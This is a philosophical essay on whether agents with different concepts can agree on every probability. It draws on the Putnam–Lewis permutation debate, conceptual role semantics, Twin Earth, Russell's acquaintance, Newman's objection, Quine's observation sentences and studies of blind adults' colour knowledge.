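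Lewis's reply seems right. He also offers an explanation of why Putnam's view is tempting. Suppose a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. If one person fits the description, the name refers to that person. The detective could even name two culprits together, Jack and Jill, by describing what each did and how they are related. But this only works because the detective's other words already refer to things. If we tried to give all our words reference at once, by letting them refer to whatever would make our total theory true, almost any consistent theory would be true in almost any world that contained enough things. Lewis calls this view global descriptivism and takes the absurd result to refute it. He notes that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman anticipated the argument in 1928.

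This argument goes further than the permutation argument. Suppose a speaker believes that Pip glows, but only the right lamp glows. A permutation preserves falsehoods as well as truths, so the belief is false on both the plain reading and the swapped one. A global descriptivist could instead make the belief true by letting "Pip" refer to the right lamp and leaving "glows" alone. If reference were this easy to adjust, we could hardly be wrong about anything except how many things there are. Putnam didn't accept that reference is radically indeterminate. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, he thought this indeterminacy was an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, on which even an ideal theory might be false because the world is not as the theory describes it.

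The philosopher Jody Azzouni points out that Putnam always discusses "operational" and "theoretical" constraints on reference before giving a permutation argument. Theoretical constraints are usually a set of sentences that must keep their truth-values, and Azzouni agrees that they do little to fix what the words in those sentences refer to. An agent's credences are a similar constraint, except that they specify how probable each sentence is instead of which sentences are true. A permutation can preserve these probabilities as easily as it preserves truth-values.

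Putnam and Lewis therefore do not disagree about probabilities. If Lewis is right, causal contact could fix reference, but through what actually happens between a speaker and a thing rather than through how probable the speaker considers any sentence. If Putnam is right, the speaker's beliefs about causes do not fix reference either.

### Whether some properties are easier to mean

Lewis thinks that causal theories of reference often work but sometimes fail, and he would rather include causal facts among the descriptions that speakers associate with a word. Adding such descriptions is just more theory, so he looks for a constraint in the things that words might refer to. The idea comes from G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist but recommended it to realists.

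Most classes of things are arbitrary, and only a few follow real similarities. Lewis calls a class more "eligible" the more closely it follows them. Silver things are more eligible than metal things, which are more eligible than green things. "Grue" things, a philosopher's category of things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, are less eligible than green things, and completely miscellaneous classes are less eligible still. Other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one whose referents are most eligible overall.

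Eligibility counts against the swapped reading of the lamp language, because glowing things resemble one another, while lamps whose neighbour glows may have nothing else in common. Cats are likewise more eligible referents than cat*s.

Speakers can still refer to something ineligible. Lewis himself refers to an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The best interpretation balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of what speakers believe. This also explains how people could talk about cats long before they had a word for the charge of a particle. For a physicalist like Lewis, charge and mass are among the most eligible properties of all, but an interpretation on which "cat" referred to charge would make most of what people say about cats false. Cats are still fairly eligible, because the chain of definitions from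 fundamental physics to cats, though long, is much shorter than the chain to an arbitrary class.

Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". He could also repeat that a theory of eligibility is just more theory, since a permutation can reinterpret the word "eligible" too. Lewis answers, as before, that the referents must actually be eligible, not merely make sentences about eligibility true. The more serious objection is to Lewis's metaphysics. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls it "anti-nominalism", because it takes classes to be real and divides them into arbitrary and natural ones. Anyone who thinks that classifications only reflect their makers' interests will reject it. Lewis answers that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that a physicalist should take this claim at face value.

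Even if Lewis is right, eligibility doesn't rule out every alternative. Suppose a single switch controls both lamps, so the only possibilities are that both glow or neither does. Swapping the lamps then changes only the reference of "Pip", and "glows" keeps its plain meaning. The two lamps are equally eligible. Frege's geometry raises the same difficulty, because points and planes both seem to be natural classes.

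Quine's best-known example is harder to dismiss as artificial. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and wonders whether the word refers to rabbits, to parts still attached to a rabbit, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Lewis admits that rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He accepts that some indeterminacy will remain, but only a moderate kind, in which the rival interpretations have much in common.

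### From possible readings to actual speakers

Putnam's theorem guarantees that another reading of a language exists, but not that anyone uses it or that there is no fact about which reading is right. In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) separates two steps in an argument given by Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson. The first uses proxy functions and is meant to show that people's use of a language, understood as their behaviour, is compatible with endlessly many relations of reference. The second adds the premise that only this use determines reference, and concludes that there is no fact about what words refer to. The argument about credence has the same gap, since something else might fix reference even though probabilities do not.

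The argument also does not show that any two actual agents refer to different things. Suppose that Ann and Bob assign the same probability to every sentence about the lamps. If only probabilities bear on reference, nothing could make Ann's "Pip" refer to the left lamp and Bob's to the right, so the name would be equally indeterminate for both. If causal contact or eligibility also matters, Ann and Bob could refer to different lamps, but only because of facts about contact or eligibility.

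Ordinary contact with different objects can change what a word refers to, but it is not enough to keep every sentence's probability the same. Suppose that Ann's room contains the left lamp and Bob's contains the right one, and each calls the lamp in the room "Pip". They refer to different lamps and make different claims when they say "Pip glows". With the credences in the table, Ann would give her claim 0.7 and Bob would give his 0.6. For their sentences to express the same proposition, the difference between Ann's "glows" and Bob's would have to exactly compensate for the difference in what "Pip" refers to.

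We might try to arrange this by crossing some wires. Bob now watches two dials, one for each lamp, and uses "Pip" for the lamp he associates with the right-hand dial. Unknown to him, the right-hand dial responds to light from the left lamp, and the left-hand dial to light from the right. He then says "Pip glows" whenever Ann does. A causal theorist has good reason to hold that his "Pip" refers to the left lamp, as Ann's does, because that lamp causes him to say "Pip glows". On another reading, which might seem correct, his "Pip" refers to the right lamp and his "glows" applies to a lamp when the other one glows. Lewis's constraint also favours the first reading, which lets "glows" stand for glowing.

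The case isn't decisive, because Bob might have some other contact with the right lamp that made "Pip" refer to it. But it does suggest that it would be hard to find two actual speakers who differed as the plain and swapped readings do. The facts most likely to give words a definite reference also tend to rule out the strange readings.

Even if two agents did give every sentence the same probability while referring to different things, they might still have the same concepts, and the original question is about agents with different concepts. Bob could draw the same inferences from "Pip glows" as Ann does, and change his mind on the same evidence. If a sentence's meaning is the part it plays in such reasoning, he and Ann mean the same thing by it, even if they refer to different lamps.

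## Theories on which meaning consists in probabilities

Conceptual role semantics is the view that a sentence's meaning is the part it plays in reasoning. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept of a vixen just means being prepared to make inferences such as "a female fox is a vixen" and "a vixen is a mammal".

Suppose that a sentence's meaning consists entirely in how its probability responds to evidence. Then, by definition, two agents who mean different things by the same sentence can't agree on all their conditional probabilities.

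### Field's definition of conceptual role

In *Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role* (1977), the philosopher Hartry Field used conditional probabilities to define a conceptual role. As Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, reports the definition, A and B have the same role for a speaker if and only if

Cr(A | C) = Cr(B | C) for every other sentence C.

Equal credences without any supposition would not be enough. Edwards (1991), in *Extensionalist Semantics after Quine*, gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Grass is green", of which most people are equally sure. Suppose, though, that below 0°C all objects take on a bluish tinge for which the human eye compensates. On that supposition people should be less sure that snow is white but just as sure that grass is green, so the sentences have different roles. (This assumes either that people are slightly less than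 certain about snow or that conditional probabilities are basic. Under the ratio formula, a claim with a credence of exactly 1 keeps it on every supposition with a positive credence.)

Two sentences can also have different roles when they refer to the same thing. For Utterson, "Jekyll is ill" and "Hyde is ill" have different roles, although both are about one man. But Field's definition only allows comparisons between sentences in one speaker's mind. He thought roles could show whether two sentences mean the same to one speaker, but not whether a sentence means the same to two speakers. He therefore did not hold that agents with the same conditional probabilities must share their meanings, and he distrusted the further step needed to reach that conclusion.

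Block traces this distrust to the problem of "collateral information". If one person is ready to infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and another is not, they seem to have different opinions about tigers. But if one of them also refused to infer "animal" from "tiger", we might suspect that that person meant something else by the word. We can't tell from a list of conditional probabilities which differences are in opinion and which are in meaning.

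The roles of even one speaker's words keep changing. When the speaker learns E, the Bayesian rule replaces Cr(A | C) with Cr(A | C and E), which is often a different number. Edwards objects that nobody could then have the same thought before and after learning something. A defender might instead compare the probabilities people started with, before they had any evidence. Two people with a common prior would then mean the same by their words, whatever they had learned since. But nobody gives probabilities to English sentences before learning English, and people learn English from evidence.

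No actual person could have a complete conceptual role of this kind. The philosopher Gilbert Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion conditional probabilities, since they can be combined in 2³⁰ ways. Block adds that updating probabilities doesn't explain where new hypotheses come from. Someone whose hypothesis fails may revise an old idea to form a variant of it, and Block counts this step as part of conceptual role too. If he is right, two agents could have all the same probabilities and still differ in conceptual role, because they would think of different hypotheses next.

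Field added reference as a second component of meaning. On his account, the German sentence "Beethoven wohnte in Deutschland" is true if "Beethoven" stands for one thing, "Deutschland" stands for another, and "wohnte in" stands for a relation that the first has to the second. A causal theory then has to explain what makes a word stand for a thing. Reference lets us compare two people's words by what they stand for, even if the people have very different beliefs.

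It also explains how we learn from others. If a friend in Madrid believes that it is raining there, her conceptual roles may help us predict that she will take an umbrella. To conclude that it is raining, we also have to assume that her belief is about Madrid and likely to be true. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer first accepted this argument but later rejected it, because people are reliable about some things and not others, and he saw no good way to specify the ideal conditions under which their reliability would determine what their thoughts refer to.

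### Telling a change of concept from a change of belief

If every change in probability changed a sentence's meaning, we could not distinguish learning that some bachelors are tidy from starting to use "bachelor" differently. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, proposes a principled test for telling the two apart. He is responding to Quine's 1951 argument that people can hold any statement true whatever happens, as long as they adjust enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson had already drawn a similar distinction in reply to Quine, between rejecting a statement as false and changing what its words mean.

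In his example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. He then learns of a tidy, unmarried man of 25, and replies that the man isn't a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. To find out whether Fred has changed his concept, we should ask what probability he would have given his sentence beforehand, supposing that such a man existed. The numbers below are invented.

| Fred's response to the evidence | Credence before | Credence before, supposing the evidence | Credence after | What has changed |
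|---|---|---|---|---|
| He gives up the sentence | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | His belief |
| He keeps the sentence, as he always would have | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither his belief in it nor his concept, which was unusual all along |
| He keeps the sentence, though he previously would not have | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | His concept, unless he is being irrational |

The reasoning depends on the Bayesian rule for learning, which applies to a sentence only if Fred is fully rational, gains no other evidence, and keeps the sentence's content the same. The rule requires his credence afterwards to be 0.02, but in the bottom row it is 0.95. So if he is fully rational and has gained no other evidence, the content of his sentence has changed.

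The test assumes that the words describing the evidence keep their meaning. Fred later hears of a man of 35 with a spotless flat, and insists that the man is untidy because his sock drawer is a mess. If we had described the evidence as "a tidy man of 35", we would have needed to know whether Fred's use of "tidy" had changed too. Chalmers connects this difficulty with Quine's argument that a speaker's dispositions fit many assignments of reference. The permuted readings of the lamp language also illustrate Quine's argument.

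Applying the test to two people requires more care, because no rule of rationality makes one person's credences follow from another's. We would have to compare their verdicts on particular cases, as with Ann's and Bob's uses of "red", and describe each case so fully that no question of fact remained. If both reason ideally and still disagree, Chalmers's account implies that they mean different things.

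Only probabilities conditional on a complete description of a situation would then bear on meaning. Other conditional probabilities also reflect what a speaker expects the world to be like. Two people could disagree about how dangerous tigers are and still mean the same thing by "tiger", provided they would classify the animals in every fully described situation the same way.

### Davidson's unified theory

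Chalmers assumes that we can find out how probable a speaker considers a sentence. In work from 1980 on, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could do this without already knowing what any of the speaker's sentences mean. His "unified theory" starts from preferences between sentences. The interpreter observes which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, which doesn't require understanding either one.

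Davidson adapted a decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a claim is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If we give a claim that is certain to be true a desirability of 0, it follows for any sentence S that

Cr(S) × des(S) + Cr(not S) × des(not S) = 0.

Suppose the speaker's preferences show that S has a desirability of 1 and its negation a desirability of −4. The speaker's credence in S must then be 0.8, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. Learning that S is true would be only mildly good news because the speaker already expects it.

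To use this equation, the interpreter has to know which sentence is the negation of which, and preferences help here too. The equation implies that a sentence and its negation can't both be better than a certainty, so an expression that always turns welcome sentences into unwelcome ones, and vice versa, may mean "not". Davidson worked with "not both" instead, from which one can define "not", "and" and "or".

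The interpreter assigns meanings last. The interpreter notes which sentences become more probable for the speaker when it rains or when a rabbit runs past, and which sentences support which others, then looks for truth conditions that make the speaker's beliefs mostly true and consistent.

However, preferences may not determine the credences uniquely. The speaker's preferences could also fit a credence of 0.88 in S, with desirabilities of about 0.91 for S and −6.67 for its negation, if we adjusted the speaker's other credences and desirabilities to match. Jeffrey's theory excludes such alternatives only if there is no limit to how good or how bad the speaker thinks things could be. Even when the credences are settled, more than one assignment of reference may fit them. Davidson thought the choice between these assignments was as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

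Davidson treats both the probabilities a speaker gives to sentences and the events that prompt the speaker's beliefs as evidence of meaning. If two speakers gave every sentence the same probability in the same surroundings, an interpreter would have no reason to give their sentences different meanings. This supports the view that speakers who agree on the probability of every sentence also mean the same things by their sentences, but it doesn't make that view true by definition.

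### Whether people who differ in any belief can agree

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that conceptual role theories lead to holism, the view that the meaning of each expression depends on its relations to every other expression in the language. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) explains why. The theorist could avoid holism by counting only inferences that are valid by definition toward meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "male". But Quine had challenged the distinction between these inferences and those that merely reflect a speaker's opinions. Without that distinction, it seems that every inference has to count.

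No two people share all their opinions, so on this view no two people would mean the same by any word. Deniz and Sade would not contradict each other about whether vaccines are safe, because they would mean different things by "vaccine". Even two people who both called vaccines safe would not agree if they differed about anything else. The view implies that agents with different concepts cannot agree, but it also implies that no two actual people agree.

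Fodor and Lepore also objected that people understand new sentences by combining the meanings of their parts, whereas conceptual roles don't combine like this. Someone may give "This is dangerous" a probability of 0.1 given that the thing is rattling, 0.2 given that it is a snake, and 0.9 given that it is a rattling snake. The first two numbers don't determine the third. Theorists who exclude ordinary opinions from meaning can reply that the 0.9 reflects a belief about rattling snakes and is not part of what "rattling snake" means.

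Block offers another solution, replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, which he compares to replacing belief with degrees of belief. An author who believes every sentence in a book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake, seems inconsistent. But if the book makes 200 independent claims and the author gives each a credence of 0.99, the credence that all of them are true is only about 0.13, so the author can consistently expect a mistake. Edwards objects that once we accept anything looser than sameness of role, there is no clear place to stop. But degrees of similarity can be useful without a stopping place. For example, if two people with a common prior interpret a sentence differently only in situations with a total probability of 0.01, Halpern and Kets's result limits how far they can knowingly differ over it.

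Similarity can explain how people approximately agree, but the holist may still insist that they do not believe the same thing. Valente, in *Communicating and Disagreeing with Distinct Concepts*, rejects the principle behind this objection, that two people genuinely agree only if they share a concept. For Valente, a concept is a rule that determines what falls under it. People who follow different rules can still agree if the rules themselves guarantee that their concepts pick out the same things.

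A case from the philosopher Brian Loar shows why a guarantee seems necessary. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Unknown to them, the same man is now being interviewed on television. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones has the right man in mind but has misunderstood Smith, because nothing in their ways of thinking of the man ensures that they are thinking of the same person.

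In the arthritis case, the patient might use "arthritis" for whatever condition his doctor means by it. His rule for using the word would differ from the doctor's, but it would guarantee that they are talking about the same condition, so on Valente's account they could agree that he has arthritis in his knuckles. If the patient instead used the word for any inflammation of joints or muscles, and would not accept correction, his rule would not guarantee this. Both might give a probability of 0.9 to "He has arthritis in his knuckles", but they would not be agreeing in Valente's sense.

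Valente's proposal answers the claim that people with different concepts can never agree, but only if we accept that some rules matter more than the rest of what a person believes, which a strict holist would deny. It also doesn't show that people with different concepts can agree on every probability. The patient who defers to his doctor may be unsure whether the doctor uses "arthritis" only for joints. Supposing his thigh is inflamed, he might give a probability of 0.4 to having arthritis there, while the doctor gives 0.

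### Twin Earth

Valente's cases involve different concepts that pick out the same things. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example reverses this. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and behaves like water, is a different substance, XYZ. A person on Earth has a twin there who matches them particle for particle (ignoring the water in their bodies). Putnam argued that "water" refers to H₂O when the person on Earth says it and to XYZ when the twin does.

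In Block's version, both have their trousers on fire beside a swimming pool. Each thinks "Water puts out fires" and jumps in. The sentence plays the same role in their reasoning and has the same probability for both, on every supposition. This shared role explains why both jump, but doesn't determine which liquid each is thinking about.

Another of Block's examples shows that the twins may not even agree. Two teenage duplicates, one on each planet, are equally sure that "Michael Jackson struts". Only the Earth teenager is right, because the Michael Jackson on Twin Earth cannot strut and a stuntman does it for him. The teenagers' credences match but are about different people. Unlike the swapped reading of the lamp language, this example needs no strange reinterpretation of "struts", because it doesn't require the teenagers' sentences to be true in the same situations.

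Block therefore combines roles inside the head with reference outside it, much as Field did. Fodor and Lepore asked what would connect the two. Why couldn't a sentence have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block answers that everyone who accepts that sentences have both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they call both meaning.

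Harman preferred a single component, a role that includes the things people perceive and act on. The twins then differ in role. But suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Harman agreed with Putnam that this message is false, so he had to define the role by the astronaut's normal surroundings rather than by the lake. Block objects that such revisions in effect reintroduce a theory of reference.

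### Where the thesis is true, false or trivial

Whether agents can agree on every probability while meaning different things depends partly on what makes a claim the same for both of them.

| What meaning is | Is the thesis true? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence's whole probabilistic role, which also determines what it claims | False by definition | Agents who agree on every claim have sentences with the same roles |
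| Reference alone | Trivially true for concepts, false for words | How agents think of a thing doesn't affect the claim, but words for the same thing mean the same |
| Probabilistic role together with reference, where credences ignore the reference | True, but only in a weak sense | The twins share every credence but refer to different liquids |
| A wider role, as Block describes it | True if the additional parts count as meaning | Agents with the same credences may think of different new hypotheses |
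| The possible situations to which a word applies, as on Chalmers's account | True | Agents can agree about the situations while their words divide them differently |

The version of the thesis in the bottom row is the most interesting, because the agents agree about something and the difference in their words affects what they say. It also allows for agents whose words have no exact translation. Suppose that, on the earlier scale of shades from 0 to 100, Ann's four colour words change at 30, 60 and 90, while Bob's change at 25, 50 and 75. Neither has words for numbers. None of Ann's words, alone or joined by "or", covers the same shades as any word or combination of Bob's, except when all four are joined to cover the whole scale. The nearest translation of Bob's word for shades from 25 to 50 might be Ann's word for shades from 30 to 60, but the two words differ on 15 per cent of the cards.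 Ann and Bob can still expect every shade to the same degree.

A strict role theorist will say that Ann and Bob then have no claim to agree on, since neither can put a claim about shades 25 to 30 into words. Chalmers's approach allows such a claim if there is a neutral way to describe the shades. Ann and Bob might have one, even without shared words, if both can see the difference between a card of shade 25 and one of shade 30. According to Block, some theorists in cognitive science come close to this idea. They seem to hold that the most basic terms get their meaning from sensory content, and that the rest get theirs from their connections with those terms and with one another.

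## What sense experience contributes to concepts

If the most basic words get their meaning from sensory content, two people with different sensations would mean different things by those words, and by words defined in terms of them, even if their conversations never went wrong. In the seventeenth century, the English philosopher John Locke imagined that violets produce in one man's mind the colour sensation that marigolds produce in another's, and vice versa. Both men learned "blue" from things like violets and "yellow" from things like marigolds, so they use the words on the same occasions. Neither can compare his sensations with the other's, so they never discover the difference.

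In a passage reprinted in *Selections from An Essay*, Locke describes words as marks for the ideas in a speaker's own mind, and his "ideas" include sensations. He also imagines two men, one of whom gets from a violet the colour sensation that the other gets from a marigold. His account of words seems to imply that the two men mean different things by "blue". But Locke denies that either would be mistaken. Each could tell flowers apart by colour and understand what other people said about them. Locke also thinks that "blue" properly stands for whatever in a violet lets our eyes distinguish it, such as the texture of its parts. If so, both men ascribe the same property to a violet when they call it blue, and they can give the same probability to finding blue flowers in the next field.

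If we count the sensations people use to sort flowers as part of their concepts, the two men have different concepts and can still agree on every probability. The difference is slight, though, because their sensations form the same pattern and have only swapped places. Locke suspected that people's colour sensations are nearly alike, but he left out his reasons because he thought the question had little practical use.

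An exchange of this kind is also harder to hide than Locke supposed. Vivid yellow looks lighter than violet. If one man's sensations of marigolds and violets were exchanged, he would say that violets look lighter, and the other man would notice. The exchange can stay hidden only if it preserves every comparison between colours that people can make. Frege's two beings could exchange points and planes because projective geometry is symmetrical, but it is doubtful that human colour vision is as symmetrical.

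### Russell's private meanings

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made private experience the basis of all meaning. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912), he says that we are acquainted with whatever we are directly aware of, without inference. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with sense data such as its colour, shape and hardness, but knows the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense data. Russell's fundamental principle is that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything it is composed of.

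Russell thought these components include more than sense data. We can also be acquainted with things we remember, our own thoughts and desires, and general ideas such as whiteness and brotherhood. But to think anything about a particular thing in the world beyond what follows from a purely general description, we have to start from some particular we are acquainted with, and these particulars differ from person to person.

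In Russell's example, Otto von Bismarck could use his own name to refer directly to himself, if people are acquainted with themselves, which Russell thought probable. A friend connected certain sense data with Bismarck's body, and chance determined which of his features came to the friend's mind. People who never met him may think of him as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", and even "German" means different things to them, since it reminds one person of travels in Germany and another of the country's shape on the map.

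According to Russell, everyone would like to assert a proposition about the actual Bismarck, that he was an astute diplomat. Only Bismarck could assert it, because only he was acquainted with himself. Other people can describe this proposition and know that it is true. As long as their descriptions of Bismarck are correct, they all describe the same proposition, so they can talk about him even though their thoughts differ.

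This explains what the speakers have in common, but it doesn't give their credences a common object. Suppose Clara knows Bismarck only as the first Chancellor, and Dev knows him only as the man in a museum portrait. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to "Bismarck was an astute diplomat". If both suppose that the portrait shows a wine merchant who never left his village, Dev's credence falls and Clara's doesn't change. Their credences must therefore be about the different propositions they have in mind, not the one they both describe. Chalmers's case of Utterson, who doesn't know that Jekyll is Hyde, led to the same result.

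Six years later, Russell (1918) went further in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*. He argued that it "would be absolutely fatal if people meant the same things by their words", though he had often heard people call it a misfortune that they don't. What people mean depends on what they are acquainted with, he argued, and this differs from person to person. If they insisted on meaning the same things, they could talk only about logic. Someone who has walked along Piccadilly, a street in London, means something by its name that a person who has never been to London cannot. When a traveller describes the street abroad, the propositions conveyed to listeners are therefore quite different from those the traveller has in mind. Russell thought that if language were unambiguous, the traveller couldn't tell anyone about the street at all.

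Russell also described a logically perfect language, which would have exactly one word for every simple object. Its vocabulary would be largely private to one speaker, and it could not have proper names for Piccadilly or Socrates. So he thought people can communicate only because they mean different things by their words.

The second half of that claim depends on the premise that a word must mean something its user is acquainted with. Without the premise, the traveller and the listener could both mean the street, and the traveller would know more about it. Russell rejected this simpler account because he did not believe any single component of a fact corresponds to the word "Piccadilly". In the last of his 1918 lectures, he treats ordinary objects as series of appearances. A chair's appearance to one person is linked with its appearances to others in the room at the same moment, and with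 its later appearances. A real chair differs from a hallucination because these links hold, so the chair behaves as people expect. Russell says that someone who buys a chair also buys the appearances it will have at home.

On this account, two people in a room have different sense data that belong to one chair. They agree about the chair to the extent that they expect corresponding appearances. But if neither can inspect the other's sense data, it is unclear what makes the appearances correspond.

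### Newman's objection

One answer is that two people's sense data may share a structure, meaning a pattern of relations among the data. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell applied this idea to the physical world, arguing that we can infer the structure of whatever causes our sense data but not what the causes are like in themselves. Newman replied in 1928 that if we know only the structure of some things, we know hardly more than how many there are. Lewis credited Newman with anticipating the argument against global descriptivism.

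Suppose a physicist claims only that there are three things and that some relation puts them in order, with the first before the second and the second before the third. This claim is true of any three coins, a, b and c. We can list the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c), and say that one coin "precedes" another if the two appear as a pair in that order on the list. This relation puts the coins in order. We could make such a list for any three things, and more complicated structures only need longer lists and enough things to fill them.

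To claim anything more, the physicist has to say which relation they mean. The claim that coin a is heavier than coin b, and b heavier than c, may well be false. But to make that claim, the physicist must be able to mean weight in particular. Another description of structure won't help, because some list of pairs will fit that description too.

The objection matters for credences because, if an agent could make only structural claims, its probability for each claim would be its probability that the world contains enough things. Even if two such agents agreed on every probability, they would be agreeing only about how many things the world contains.

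Sense data offer a way to answer Newman's criticism. Someone who sees that orange looks more like red than like blue is aware of a particular relation, looking alike, and not merely of the fact that some relation has a certain structure. Once a few of a theory's relations are identified in this way, the theory has consequences that experience could contradict. Russell accepted the criticism and replied in a letter that he had always assumed some direct knowledge of how sense data are related to the rest of the world, such as their continuity with it in space and time.

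Even if sense experience fixes the observable part of a theory, it may leave the hidden part almost unconstrained. Suppose two doctors can see who has a rash, and one claims that some hidden property belongs to all and only the patients with the rash. Being on a list of those patients is always such a property, so unless something restricts what counts as a property, the claim adds nothing to what the doctors can observe. Lewis's view that some properties are more eligible than others lets us understand the doctor to mean a natural property, such as an infection, but this restriction doesn't come from sense experience.

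Newman's argument also doesn't require two people to have the same sensations. Each needs some contact with the world that isn't purely structural, and Locke's two men both have it. Violets produce a different sensation in each man, but both sensations depend on the same thing in the flower.

### Quine's observation sentences

Quine wanted to connect language with experience without appealing to private sense data, so he started from the triggering of a person's sensory nerve endings, which other people can in principle study. Observation sentences, such as "It's raining" or "There's a rabbit", are the sentences most directly connected with this stimulation. A speaker will accept or reject them on the spot, and witnesses of the same scene will judge them alike. Stimulation prompts the speaker to accept the sentence as a whole, so proxy functions don't disturb its connection with experience.

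Quine at first compared sentences by the stimulations that would lead people to accept or reject them. This makes it hard to compare two speakers, because no two people share nerve endings, and the number and layout of nerve endings differ from body to body. If Ann and Bob both say "There's a rabbit", they have not literally undergone the same stimulation. Davidson suggested looking instead to the rabbit itself, as the common cause of what they say. Quine resisted this because he wanted to explain how people come to talk about objects such as rabbits in the first place.

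In *Progress on Two Fronts* (1996), Quine gave an answer that avoids comparing one person's nerves with another's. Each person treats some of their own stimulations as more alike than others. We can test this by training someone to respond to one stimulation and checking whether the response carries over to another. Writing s_A(x) for the stimulation Ann receives from scene x, and s_B(x) for Bob's, we can express the condition Quine needed roughly as follows:

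s_A(x) and s_A(y) are similar for Ann ⇔ s_B(x) and s_B(y) are similar for Bob.

Each side of this condition concerns only one person. If it holds for most scenes, a child who learns to say "rabbit" in a few scenes that a parent finds alike will go on to say it in roughly the same scenes as the parent would.

Quine used natural selection to explain why standards of similarity are alike even in people who have never met. Animals expect similar stimulations to be followed by similar events, and those whose standards of similarity fit their surroundings were more likely to survive. Human beings inherited their standards from ancestors whose surroundings were much alike.

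The men in Locke's story satisfy Quine's condition as long as swapping their sensations preserves all the similarities, so Quine doesn't need to ask whether violets look the same to both. His account requires less than Russell's because it relies on matching standards of similarity, not on a shared object of acquaintance. But his explanation applies only to agents with a common evolutionary history, and their standards only have to match well enough for survival. Ann's "red" could still begin at 60 and Bob's at 50.

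Colour words pose a problem for the account when one speaker is blind. No scenes resemble one another in colour to someone born blind, so the condition fails completely for these words. If people could come to agree in their use of colour words only through shared standards of similarity, blind and sighted people should have almost nothing in common when they talk about colours.

### What blind adults know about colour

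Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the flower's texture (recounted in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). Russell likewise held that we can understand "red" only by seeing red things. He objected that defining red as the colour with the greatest wavelength merely describes it. People can know "This is red" without knowing any physics, but someone who knows the physics and has never seen red cannot understand the sentence as most people do.

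Landau and Gleitman found in 1985 that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colour is a property of physical objects that people perceive only with their eyes, so she did not make the mistake Locke predicted. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports her case along with later evidence that blind and sighted adults share a sense of which colours are alike.

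The 2019 study tested how far such agreement goes. It compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In the main task, participants sorted the names of 30 animals, written in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers recorded a 1 if a participant put both in the same pile and a 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores within each group and correlated the averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sortings ranked the pairs identically, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

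| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group's average sorting with sighted group's | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| A sighted individual with the sighted group (mean) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| A blind individual with the sighted group (mean) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How consistently sighted people put the feature into words (higher is more consistent) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The bottom row rules out the explanation that blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey". If they had, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, which sighted people described most consistently, but they agreed least about it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. They tend to think of bats, for example, as having skin like other mammals but being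 shaped like birds. This method works well for shape and texture, which vary with an animal's place in the family tree, but badly for colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink, but the blind participants' sortings showed no such groups.

Group averages can also exaggerate how much individuals agree. When participants put 13 animals in order of size, the average orders of the blind and sighted groups were almost the same. But individual blind participants' orders agreed with the online group's order by about 50 per cent on average, compared with 81 per cent for sighted participants in the laboratory. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, a 2025 study, reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

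Most of these differences look like differences in belief rather than in concepts. A blind person who puts polar bears and swans in separate piles doesn't know that both are white, and could learn it from one sentence. They need not understand "same colour" differently. The test Chalmers proposed for Fred's bachelors would give the same result if, even before learning this, the blind person would have put the two animals together on the supposition that both are white.

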